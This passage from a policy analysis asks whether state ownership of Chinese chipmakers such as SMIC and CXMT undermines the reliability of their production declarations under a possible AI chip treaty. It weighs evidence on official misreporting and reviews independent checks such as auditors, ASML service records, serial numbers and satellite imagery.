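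HSMC counts against a simple version of the second premise. A public stake didn't give the district accurate information about the company, let alone control over its records, and the central government didn't stop the project before it had wasted a great deal of money. But supervising every local project in China is much harder than giving one secret order to SMIC, whose advanced production is in a few places and whose leaders Beijing knows well. HSMC is better evidence that Chinese figures can be wrong by accident than that Beijing couldn't falsify them on purpose.

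Accidental overstatement could still damage a treaty. Suppose a country's real fabs can start 200,000 wafers a month, and a local government reports another 30,000 from a fab that doesn't exist. The country declares 230,000 in good faith. If the treaty then requires a 10 percent cut, the new limit is 207,000, so the country can comply without closing any production lines and could even add capacity for another 7,000 wafers a month.

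An inspectorate could catch this error more easily than most, since one visit would show that the fab wasn't running. It should also ask what happened to the equipment. A lithography machine from a failed fab can make chips elsewhere, and its new owner may not be on any list of declared sites.

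## Whether public bodies report less truthfully than private firms

Konisky and Teodoro found in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) that American governments break environmental rules more often than private firms do, and that regulators penalize governments less often. The study measures violations and penalties, not lying, so it doesn't show that public bodies are less truthful.

Only misreporting bears directly on whether to believe a production declaration. Rule-breaking and weak enforcement are separate problems, though weak enforcement makes misreporting safer. For example, if a power plant emits too much soot and reports the true amount, it has broken a rule but has not misreported. If it reports a lower figure, it has done both. If the regulator finds out and does nothing, enforcement is weak, whatever the plant reported.

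### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments, mostly local ones, owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. Public and private facilities in these sectors do much the same work under the same laws. The comparison adjusts for factors including each facility's past record, the state where it is located, and the income and poverty of the surrounding county.

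| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations in drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
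| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

These percentages make the differences in clean-air violations sound larger than they are. In a typical year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke some clean-air rule, and about 5 percent were high-priority violators, a status for serious and often persistent breaches. Public ownership added about one percentage point to each figure. When Konisky and Teodoro repeated the test on large air polluters of every kind, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how varied those facilities are, but it is still a reason to be cautious about applying the result to fabs.

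The monitoring violations are the most relevant to production declarations. A water utility commits one when it takes too few samples, analyzes them badly, or is slow to report a problem. Regulators then get information late or not at all, but what they do get isn't necessarily false. A utility might skip a test to hide a bad result or because it is short of staff, and the count of violations includes both cases.

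Konisky and Teodoro's explanation rests more on money and politics than on dishonesty. A private firm can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. Regulators also have less power over a public agency, because they can rarely threaten to close it and a fine takes money from the public it serves.

Only part of this explanation fits SMIC. The company sells chips commercially and raises money from investors, so it doesn't need a city council to fund accurate wafer counts. But the Chinese government would be about as reluctant to close its most advanced chipmaker as an American state would be to close a city's only water utility. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about weak enforcement than as evidence about SMIC's figures.

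### Air-quality readings in China

There is much better evidence of false reporting by Chinese city governments. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to reported air pollution when cities lost control of the data. They looked mainly at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across.

Local environmental bureaus in China used to collect air quality readings and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Beijing judged local officials partly on air quality, which gave the officials a reason to leave out the most polluted hours or report lower numbers. In 2012, the government began to build an automated network that sent readings to Beijing in real time. The instruments and the method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so the main change was that local officials could no longer easily alter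 the data.

Greenstone and colleagues compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Reported PM10 immediately jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did readings from American consulates in five cities. The air hadn't suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier figures must have been too low.

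The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline. This matters because a city that chose its own date could have hidden earlier underreporting by timing the switch for a season when the air was getting cleaner. Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite and weather data to estimate what the old readings should have been, and their corrected average is 29 percent higher than the reported one.

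Of the 74 cities with complete enough data for a separate test, 33 had a clear jump indicating underreporting. Underreporting was more common in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air, where accurate figures would have hurt officials most.

Officials also seem to have falsified mainly the PM10 readings, which determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the score, rose by only 6 percent after automation, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change. Similarly, under a chip treaty that limited finished chips but not wafer starts, a fab might lie only about its yield.

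The study has no private comparison group, because local governments ran the monitoring before automation. It shows that public officials will falsify a figure when their careers depend on it and they control the data, but a private plant manager in the same position might do the same. The officials were also deceiving Beijing, which ordered the automated monitoring that exposed them. The study is therefore good evidence that a Chinese national authority shouldn't rely on local governments for its figures, but much weaker evidence that the central government would lie to a treaty partner.

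Later events suggest that private operators aren't a complete solution. City governments ran the new automated stations at first, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016, the central government handed the stations to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the chance that a city had given other government contracts to the firm running its stations then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent.

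After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but satellite readings didn't. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65 and 130 percent of any improvement from the reform. Environmental enforcement against polluting firms near the stations also declined, apparently because of the false readings. The contracts don't prove a corrupt bargain in any particular city, but the overall pattern is hard to explain without corruption. The central government paid private firms to run the stations, but the cities could still offer those firms other business.

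### Company accounts

China's stock markets allow a more direct comparison, since state-owned and private companies there publish accounts under the same rules. Most of the research is on earnings management, which means using accounting choices or the timing of deals to make profits look better or worse. Earnings management shows how willing managers are to mislead people who rely on their figures, though it can be legal and so isn't the same as fraud.

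Private companies reported less truthfully in two of these studies. *Private vs State Ownership and Earnings Management* (Ding, Zhang and Zhang, 2007) examined 273 Chinese companies listed in 2002 and found that the private ones inflated their profits more. Companies that managed their earnings tended to use both deals with related companies and accruals, which are revenues and costs recorded before cash changes hands.

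*State ownership and earnings management around initial public offerings* (2015) covers 437 companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Companies generally inflated their profits around the sale, but state-owned ones did so less. Two incentives, the chief executive's shareholding and the company's access to bank loans, explained 48 percent of the link with state ownership, and access to loans mattered more. A company that can easily borrow from banks has less need to impress investors.

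These managers may therefore have exaggerated less because they were under less pressure to do so, not because they were more honest than private managers. A production limit could create the opposite pressure, to understate output. A state-owned chipmaker might do so because its owner signed the treaty, while a private one might gain little from it.

Research on outright fraud points the other way. Wang, Ashton and Liu (2024) studied six types of financial statement fraud at Chinese listed companies between 2007 and 2018. They found that state ownership made companies more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. Companies under local governments were more likely to commit fraud and escape punishment than those under the central government.

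Such research is difficult mainly because nobody can count undetected frauds. Suppose regulators catch 10 of 100 state-owned companies and 10 of 100 private ones. If they catch half of the private cheats but only a quarter of the state-owned ones, then 20 private companies and 40 state-owned companies cheated, even though the public record shows 10 of each.

Wang and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of being caught. This is better than counting cases, but the results depend on assumptions about which factors affect only one of these chances. Their study is more relevant to misreporting than the studies of earnings management, but its results are less certain.

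The findings may be compatible. A state-owned company could have less reason to inflate its profits before a share sale and still be more willing to commit fraud when it expects protection. The studies also cover different years, and Chinese companies and their regulators changed a great deal between 2002 and 2018.

State ownership may also make accounts harder to check even when they are true. According to *State ownership and financial statement comparability*, a one-standard-deviation increase in state ownership reduced the comparability of Chinese companies' accounts by 36.61 percent. The effect was stronger where the central authorities had majority control. Accounts are comparable when companies doing similar business report similar figures. Without that similarity, an analyst who uses other chipmakers' costs to estimate a fab's output would find it harder to notice a suspicious number.

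Overall, this research gives a treaty partner little reason to discount SMIC's figures merely because public bodies own part of the company. The difference between local and central ownership may be more useful. If it also held for production figures, the partner would have more reason to scrutinize a fab backed by Shenzhen than to scrutinize SMIC, whose largest public shareholders are national bodies.

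### China's subsidy notifications

The closest existing case to a chip declaration is the report a government makes to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on its own subsidies. Every two years, members must notify the WTO of all the subsidies they give to particular companies or industries, so China's notifications should include its subsidies to chipmakers. Other members can question a notification or formally report what they think is missing from it, but no inspectorate checks it, and there is no explicit penalty for leaving something out.

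China's notifications through 2022 probably left out the Big Fund's investments. Xiang, Yin and Zi (2025) compiled all of the notifications in *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* and found four forms of support: direct appropriations, grants, interest discounts and tax breaks. The Big Fund mainly buys shares, which fits none of these. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists the fund's third phase under subsidies as a capital injection in its entry *Launch of the CNY 344 billion National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund*.

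However, China may not have been obliged to report the fund. Under WTO rules, a government's purchase of shares generally counts as a subsidy only if a private investor wouldn't have accepted the same terms. China could argue that the fund invests commercially, and an outsider would need details of each deal to test that argument. But according to Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*, China uses below-market equity and borrowing much more than other economies do. If the fund invested on below-market terms, the notifications omitted one of the most important kinds of support for Chinese chipmakers.

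The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025) describes a long record of late and incomplete subsidy reporting by China. China joined the WTO in 2001 but first notified it of subsidies in 2006, and it reported no local subsidies until 2016. The report says that the 2018 notification "drastically under-reported" important programs, including those for semiconductors. It calls the 2019 notification, with about 500 programs, a minor step forward, but says that the 2023 one mostly covered social welfare and other programs that China didn't need to report.

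The U.S. Department of Commerce also says that China is the only member that has refused to answer any questions about programs missing from its notifications. In 2020, the United States asked for the legal texts behind some of China's support for chips and fishing. China had 45 days to reply in writing, but by January 2025 it had provided none of the documents. The report is inconsistent about whether China rejected the request or never formally answered it.

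This account comes from a party that competes with China in chips. China's Commerce Ministry rejected a critical report and said that the country's industrial subsidies "strictly comply" with WTO rules, according to The Standard's *China backs talks on fair competition subsidies vice commerce minister says*. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that a Chinese representative at a WTO meeting accused the United States of double standards over its plan to spend $53 billion on domestic chip production and research. These general replies don't settle whether China should have reported the Big Fund.

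Xiang and colleagues tested China's notifications more systematically and reached a fairly favorable conclusion. They confirmed the accuracy of at least 70 percent of the notified programs, which accounted for 99 percent of the reported value. They also found 12 new tax breaks from 2021 that clearly required notification, and China had reported all of them.

The most useful test by Xiang and colleagues uses evidence that China didn't supply. When the United States investigates whether imports are unfairly subsidized, its officials list the Chinese subsidies they believe they have found. The researchers collected 3,559 mentions of subsidies from these lists, excluded the vague ones, and matched about 80 percent of the rest to China's notifications. The missing subsidies weren't concentrated in industries with more research spending or more state-owned companies, where one might expect them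 if China were hiding its strategic programs.

This test isn't very informative about chips, though. The investigations cover goods that compete with American products, such as steel and solar panels, and they list only what American officials could find. The data on industry characteristics also end in 2013, a year before the Big Fund began. Xiang and colleagues, who openly criticize the American complaints, don't claim that the notifications are complete.

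China's notifications may therefore be mostly accurate about the programs they list, yet leave out an important category of support. China publicly announced the Big Fund, and SMIC's filings describe its shareholders, so secrecy doesn't explain such an omission well. A dispute over what counts as a subsidy is at least as plausible. A chip treaty could reduce such disputes by specifying whether pilot lines, military production and partly finished chips count as output.

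Leaving the fund out of the notifications also makes it easier for outsiders to disagree about its size. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, says China's 2014 guidelines called for a $150 billion fund. The Department of Commerce puts the amount initially earmarked at about $50.4 billion. The registered capital of the three phases totals 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion at the exchange rate Global Trade Alert uses. These figures probably count different plans and phases, and none measures how much of the money was a subsidy.

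Poor reporting to the WTO is also common. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) reported that 100 members hadn't submitted their 2025 notifications by the end of April 2026. China, the United States and the European Union have submitted theirs for every year through 2022. Xiang and colleagues found that, among major economies, the United States left the largest share of mandatory questions unanswered in its 2023 notification.

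Every WTO notification comes from a government, so the WTO's experience can't show whether governments are less truthful than private firms. It does show that a declaration may settle little when nobody inspects and omissions go unpunished. The United States acted against China's chip industry without waiting for better notifications. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) announced a tariff on Chinese semiconductors that starts at zero and will rise in June 2027.

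### From soot and subsidies to chips

None of these studies concerns a product whose output a government wants to keep secret, so their numbers can't be applied directly to fabs. Even if they could, the American difference would have only a small effect, and whether domestic checks are independent would matter considerably more. Suppose, for illustration, that public ownership raised the chance of a treaty violation by a fifth, from 20 to 24 percent. If a violator could get a clean report past domestic checks half the time, the chance of a violation after a clean report would be just under 14 percent, compared with 11 percent without the increase.

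The Chinese air readings were much less accurate. If a country understated its chip production by as much as the corrected PM10 data suggest officials understated pollution, it would declare 100,000 chips a month when it made 129,000. But that estimate comes from a period when nobody validated the officials' figures, and it doesn't show how much of the error was due to public ownership.

The motives for misreporting also differ from those under a chip treaty. Chinese city officials understated pollution to help their careers, and companies inflated profits to attract investors. They misled their superiors or shareholders, while the central government had at least some interest in accurate figures. Under a chip treaty, the central government might itself want the false figure. The evidence therefore applies better to a company or city deceiving Beijing than to Beijing deceiving a treaty partner.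 Only the WTO notifications are Beijing's own reports to other governments, and they concern money that it had largely announced in public.

The problem could be worse for AI chips than for air pollution, because chips have strategic value and a government has more to gain by hiding them. It would also put more effort into keeping the figures consistent. If it controlled both a fab and the fab's main domestic suppliers, it might be able to adjust all their records, whereas the mayor of a polluted city couldn't alter the satellite data.

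Outsiders can also measure air without permission. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared official hourly readings with those from American diplomatic buildings in five Chinese cities between 2015 and 2017. Outsiders cannot measure the yield of SMIC's seven-nanometer line in this way, so if researchers never found a false Chinese chip figure, that would be only weak evidence that the figures were true.

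People may falsify a figure when they control the data and are held responsible for the result, and this is probably the risk that applies best to chip declarations. But it also applies to private fabs, whose managers hold the production records and would be held responsible for a breach of the limit. It is therefore a better argument for having someone other than the operator count production than for trusting private operators.

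An inspectorate could copy the design of the air-quality study by installing automatic wafer counters at different fabs on different dates and checking whether reported wafer starts jumped when the counters arrived. A jump without a matching rise in electricity use would suggest that earlier declarations were too low. The inspectorate would have to give fabs little notice, because a fab that knew the date could raise its reported figures gradually beforehand.

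## Independent checks that remain when the state is the owner

The third premise of the argument from ownership is that the domestic bodies that check a chipmaker's records are not independent of the state. This is mostly true of auditors, regulators and employees in China, because the state can punish all of them. But foreign equipment makers, foreign customers and satellite operators also have evidence about a fab, and Beijing has much less power over them.

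A check is independent if the declarant can neither direct nor punish its source. Few sources fully meet both conditions, and those that come closest tend to know little about wafers and yields.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report the results to the state regulator.

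An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, had to renew its certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. Despite these rules, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

All 473 eligible plants in two regions entered the experiment. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

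- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The agency also repeated readings at some of the plants that kept the old system. There, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also began to pollute less.

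The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, for example. The main obstacle to copying the system in China is that the regulator in the experiment wanted accurate readings, and China's might not. If China's national authority ran the pool, auditors would have little reason to expose a false figure that Beijing had ordered. A chip treaty would therefore need the inspectorate to assign the auditors, pay them and repeat some of their counts.

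### The auditors of SMIC and CXMT

Deloitte's Chinese firm gave a clean opinion on the 2023 to 2025 accounts of CXMT (长鑫科技), which appear in the company's *财务报表及审计报告* (2026). SMIC used Ernst & Young, another of the "Big Four" international audit networks, in the early 2020s.

Press reports in 2023 said Chinese officials had urged state-owned companies to stop using these networks because of worries about data security. CXMT still chose Deloitte, but it says it stopped being state-controlled in 2020, so any such advice may never have applied to it.

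Auditors with foreign brands are less independent of Beijing than they may appear. The Big Four's mainland firms are Chinese partnerships that need a license from the finance ministry, which is also the largest shareholder in the third phase of the Big Fund. In 2024, the ministry suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months over its audits of Evergrande, a private property developer that had inflated its revenue. That penalty gives auditors a strong reason to catch fraud that the ministry wants to stop, but the same power could also make them very reluctant to question a figure that the government wanted.

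International audit networks have reputations to protect, and they could lose clients elsewhere after a scandal at a Chinese chipmaker. Foreign regulators add little pressure. American inspectors gained access in 2022 to the working papers of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, but only for companies whose shares trade in the United States. SMIC left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019, and CXMT is listed in Shanghai.

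Even an honest audit would be too imprecise for a treaty. Auditors check financial statements rather than wafer counts, and they tolerate errors too small to matter to investors. Suppose a chipmaker has $12 billion in annual revenue, close to SMIC's current rate, and its auditor ignores errors below 0.5 percent of that, or $60 million. At an invented price of $10,000 per advanced wafer, the auditor could overlook 6,000 wafers. With 30 working dies per wafer, as in the invented fab at the start, those wafers would hold 180,000 AI dies.

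Michael McCaul, then chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for a "comprehensive audit of all SMIC facilities and its books", according to the electronics news site Evertiq. If China didn't agree immediately, he wanted the Commerce Department to suspend the licenses that let suppliers sell to SMIC. He wanted to find out whether SMIC was illegally making chips for Huawei, but the same threat could support a production audit that SMIC's owners neither chose nor paid for. The threat would become less effective as China learned to make its own equipment.

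### What SMIC publishes

Listed companies publish production data for investors, which outsiders can compare with a declaration. 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SMIC's third-quarter results, gives most of the relevant numbers. SMIC converts its wafer counts into 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer, the kind advanced fabs use, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one.

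| What a declaration needs | Nearest figure from SMIC, third quarter of 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts at each site | Company-wide capacity of 1,116,800 wafers a month, 97.3% in use | The split between sites |
| Process generation | 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue | Any split by process |
| Finished AI chips | 3,033,700 wafers sold | Yield, and the number and type of chips |
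| Where the chips went | 90.8% of revenue came from China | The names of the customers |

SMIC stopped dividing its wafer revenue by process generation around the start of 2022. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a stockbroker's note (付 and 王, 2026), divides the latest revenue only by use, wafer size and region. The five uses are smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected and wearable devices, and industry and cars. They add up to 100 percent, so any revenue from data-center AI chips must be included in one of them.

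*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed part of the company's record revenue to AI-related demand, citing power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. These chips support an AI system, but a treaty would mainly count its processors.

SMIC's published figures also leave a gap between wafers produced and wafers sold that is large enough to hide an advanced fab. SMIC defines utilization as the wafers it produces divided by its estimated capacity for the quarter. If capacity rose steadily from 1,096,500 wafers a month to 1,116,800, then 97.3 percent utilization implies that SMIC produced about 3.23 million wafers in the quarter, roughly 197,000 more than it sold. The difference equals about 29,000 12-inch wafers a month.

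Some wafers presumably went into stock or were used for testing, and different products may convert into 8-inch equivalents differently, so the gap doesn't mean that SMIC is hiding anything. The second-quarter figures in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) leave a similar gap, which suggests that the cause is routine. But an outsider can't tell routine causes from 29,000 undeclared wafers, so the published figures can't confirm a declaration.

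Revenue is probably harder to hide than wafers. If SMIC secretly made another 10,000 advanced wafers a month and sold them at an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would bring in $300 million a quarter, or about 9 percent of its total quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion. But SMIC could record the full amount as revenue from consumer electronics, so it wouldn't have to hide the money from its auditors.

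Chinese rules let listed companies leave state secrets and some commercial secrets out of their disclosures, so a missing figure doesn't prove that a company broke the rules.

Shared ownership may make one SMIC subsidiary, SMIC South, easier to check. International accounting standards require a parent company to publish summary accounts for any subsidiary in which outsiders own a large stake. This should apply to SMIC South because of the public funds' stake. If SMIC bought the funds out, as it did at SMIC North, it would no longer have to publish those accounts. The accounts show whether the business that runs the seven-nanometer line is growing, but they don't include wafer counts.

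### What CXMT had to reveal

The sponsoring banks' letter for CXMT's listing, *上市保荐书* (2025), says the company has three 12-inch fabs in Hefei and Beijing and ranks first in China and fourth in the world by capacity. A rank is a poor check on a declaration because CXMT could expand considerably and stay fourth.

Revenue is an even worse guide to output for memory than for logic, because memory prices swing so widely. *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* (Huang, 2026) reported that CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than eight times as high as a year earlier. Memory prices had soared over that year, and no memory maker could have built that much capacity in the same time. An estimate of CXMT's wafer output based on its sales would therefore be far too high.

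Before the listing, the Shanghai Stock Exchange sent CXMT questions on 13 subjects, including purchasing, inventories, fixed assets and dealings with related companies. CXMT's answers, in 长鑫科技 (2025), show who is behind its largest shareholder, the Hefei partnership Qinghui Jidian.

Almost all of the partnership's money is public. An investment company under a Hefei development zone supplied 51.09 percent, and one under the city supplied 48.90 percent. The general partner, a firm that CXMT's chairman Zhu Yiming controls, holds the other 0.01 percent but decides how the partnership votes on ordinary matters at CXMT. These include appointing directors, though the city's company can recommend one of the partnership's two nominees. Major changes need all three partners to agree, and if they can't, the development zone's company decides.

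With the partnership included, the public bodies named in the answers had funded at least 51.6 percent of CXMT before it listed, or about 46 percent afterward if they bought no new shares. Without the partnership, they controlled only about 30 percent of the votes before the listing. Four of CXMT's 11 directors came from public bodies. These directors don't always side with the chairman. In 2023, the city's nominee voted against a loan for the Beijing subsidiary, while Zhu's nominee voted for it.

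According to the answers, until November 2020 CXMT's predecessor also sent the city's investment companies a weekly report on its cash, and those companies' staff took part in its purchasing. CXMT says these practices ended when the city gave up control. An owner with that much access could easily have checked a production figure or helped to falsify one.

The exchange got all this from a company that needed its approval, which shows that a domestic body can ask hard questions. However, the exchange answers to China's securities regulator, an arm of the central government, so it probably wouldn't challenge a production figure that the government had chosen.

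Investors also have limited power over CXMT for now. 长鑫科技's *上市公告书* (2026), the company's listing notice, says only 6.73 percent of its shares could trade freely at first. Most other shareholders couldn't have sold in the first months even if they had stopped believing the company's figures.

### Foreign machines and the most a fab could make

Equipment makers are a better source because some are outside China and know which machines a fab has. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers with light, are the most useful to count. Chinese fabs can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they make advanced chips with older immersion machines. ASML supplies about 90 percent of these worldwide, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

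An immersion machine exposes a wafer many times before the wafer is finished. If a fab has *N* machines, each handles *r* wafers an hour for *h* hours a month, they work a share *u* of that time, and each wafer needs *e* exposures on them, then the most wafers the fab can finish in a month is

*W* = (*N* × *r* × *h* × *u*) / *e*.

As an illustration, take 20 machines that each expose 200 wafers an hour, 720 hours in a month, 70 percent uptime and 40 exposures per wafer. The machines can make about 2 million exposures a month, enough for 50,400 wafers. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

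| Assumption changed | Maximum wafers a month |
|---|---|
| None | 50,400 |
| 30 exposures per wafer | 67,200 |
| 60 exposures per wafer | 33,600 |
| 300 wafers an hour | 75,600 |
| Five extra Chinese machines at half speed | 56,700 |

The number of exposures is the weakest of these inputs because it depends on the fab's own recipe. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern seven-nanometer chip requires more than 80 lithography steps, and that an immersion machine must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. Older machines can handle some of the less demanding steps, so outsiders don't know how many remain for the immersion machines. The machines' speed is also uncertain. The models Chinese companies mostly bought in 2024 can print 275 to 330 wafers an hour but probably run more slowly in practice.

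A ceiling also can't show whether a fab is declaring less than it makes, which is the lie a treaty partner would worry about most. If the fab in the example declared 30,000 wafers a month, it could make another 20,400 without exceeding the ceiling. The calculation limits how much the fab could hide, but doesn't show whether it is hiding anything. It is better at exposing exaggerated output. Under the same assumptions, a fab with one machine could make only about 2,500 wafers a month, so if a failed project like HSMC claimed large output, a record of machine sales could quickly discredit the claim.

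For China as a whole, the ceiling is too high to be very useful. The American Enterprise Institute report estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. With the assumptions above, those machines could expose 2.7 million wafers a year. At 30 working dies per wafer, Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million AI dies for 2026 would take about 53,000 wafers, or 2 percent of that capacity. Most immersion machines presumably make memory and older logic chips, so calculating a useful ceiling requires knowing which machines serve the advanced lines.

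Service records could reveal much about where lithography machines are and how much they are used. The machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site, where a machine's logs may show how much it has run. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, which makes the light sources, has sold service contracts priced by the number of light pulses, so its bills could track use quite closely.

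With such records, the partner could work from actual exposures instead of the maximum. If the logs showed 1.6 million exposures in a month, a fab whose recipe takes 40 exposures per wafer would have made 40,000 wafers. It could still declare 30,000 by claiming that each wafer took about 53 exposures. To catch this, an inspectorate would have to check the recipe, perhaps against the fab's orders for photomasks, the patterned plates that each exposure needs.

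Beijing can't direct ASML, but it may be able to punish it. If ASML passed on its Chinese customers' data, it could lose orders from a country that accounted for more than a third of its revenue in 2024. The Dutch government could protect ASML to some extent by requiring it to report, so that cooperation wasn't its choice. State ownership of a fab has almost no effect on ASML's records, which gives them a considerable advantage over most domestic checks.

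The American Enterprise Institute report recommends that the United States and its allies stop ASML from servicing immersion machines in China that can make near-frontier chips. That might well reduce China's output, but it would also end the service visits that could show what China was producing. Governments that expect to verify a chip treaty one day should weigh that loss when considering the policy.

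Chinese-made machines would weaken the method further. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine, originally designed for 28-nanometer chips, for use at seven nanometers. No foreign company would have sales or service records for these machines, and their manufacturer would be subject to the same government as the fab. If they became common, the ceiling would cover only the part of China's capacity that relies on imported machines.

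### Insiders

Employees know things outsiders cannot see, including a fab's yield. They are also the easiest source to punish, because the company can dismiss them and the government can prosecute them under secrecy and counter-espionage laws. Those laws also cover the staff of private companies, but state ownership adds some risk because the employer has less reason to protect someone who embarrasses the state.

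Suppose 20 people know that a declared figure is false, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing this in a given year. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 63 percent. If state ownership made each person half as likely to talk, that chance would fall to 39 percent. If it instead let the government limit the secret to five people, each as likely to talk as before, the chance would fall to 22 percent.

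Limiting how many people know about hidden output may therefore matter more than frightening those who do. But a private chipmaker that wanted to hide output from everyone could also keep that group small.

Former employees who have moved abroad are harder to punish, though their relatives in China may not be. These former employees can explain how a fab keeps its records and what its yield used to be, but their knowledge soon goes out of date because fabs try hard to improve their yields.

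### Customers and journalists

Foreign customers can compare their orders with what a fab says it made, but SMIC has few of them. Customers in the United States supplied 7.8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, and those in other countries outside China supplied 1.4 percent. TrendForce (2025) puts the shares for the same quarter a year earlier at 10.8 and 3 percent. American customers spent about $250 million in each of the two quarters, so their share fell mainly because Chinese customers bought much more.

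Those foreign orders are probably for older kinds of chips. Huawei is the most important customer for AI chips, but its records are in China, it benefits from the chips, and the government can punish it. The situation is little better at CXMT, whose main customers are Chinese.

Journalists can reach people who would never speak to a foreign government. But a reporter in China would risk much more by investigating SMIC's most advanced line than by covering a failed local project like HSMC. Foreign reporters are safer, though they usually depend on insiders or suppliers. Two articles that rely on the same engineer should count as one check.

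### Evidence from the chips themselves

Laboratories can buy finished products and take apart the chips inside. The size of the die and its smallest features show which process a fab used, whatever the fab has declared. Outside analysts identified SMIC's seven-nanometer chips this way in 2022. The method works equally well for private and state-owned fabs, and the declarant can't easily stop it once the chips are on sale. But one chip shows only that a process exists, not how many chips it has produced.

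Serial numbers could supply the missing count. If a factory numbers its products in order from 1, and an analyst finds *k* of them at random with *m* as the highest number, then a good estimate of the total is

*m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1.

Nine chips with a highest serial number of 45,000 would suggest a total of about 50,000. The Allies used this kind of method to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. Their estimate for August 1942 was 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342.

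A chipmaker can defeat the method by numbering its chips at random, so a treaty would have to require ordered numbers. The chips that analysts find must also be a fair sample. If a government sent its undeclared chips straight to a secret data center, none of them would reach a laboratory.

### Satellite images

Satellites are best at finding a fab that a country has left off its list, which may never appear in audits or published accounts. A large fab is hard to disguise. 长鑫科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the Chinese original of CXMT's draft prospectus, lists a production building in Hefei with about 329,000 square meters of floor space. The site also has its own power plant, wastewater plant and stores for hazardous gases. A city-owned company built a separate 220-kilovolt power project for CXMT's second phase in Hefei.

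A Chinese fab's owner, whether public or private, can't stop foreign satellites from photographing the site, but it can hide what happens inside. If a fab converted a 28-nanometer line to seven nanometers, the building might look the same from above. Images of construction, deliveries and waste heat could help an inspectorate decide which sites to visit, but they can't show the yield or reliably distinguish 30,000 wafers a month from 40,000.

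### How the sources compare

The ranking below is a judgment about current conditions in China, with 1 as the best. Journalists have no separate row because they mostly relay information from the other sources.

| Source | Who appoints or pays it | Who can punish it | Independence | Information about output | Weaker under public ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Foreign governments and companies | Almost nobody in China | 1 | 5 | No |
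| Laboratories that take chips apart | Foreign clients | Almost nobody in China | 2 | 6 | No |
| Foreign equipment makers | Chinese fabs, as customers | Foreign governments by law; China by withholding orders | 3 | 2 | Hardly |
| Foreign customers | Themselves | China, by withholding supplies | 4 | 7 | Hardly |
| Auditors | The chipmaker | The finance ministry and securities regulator | 5 | 3 | Somewhat |
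| Employees in China | The chipmaker | The chipmaker and the state | 6 | 1 | Somewhat |
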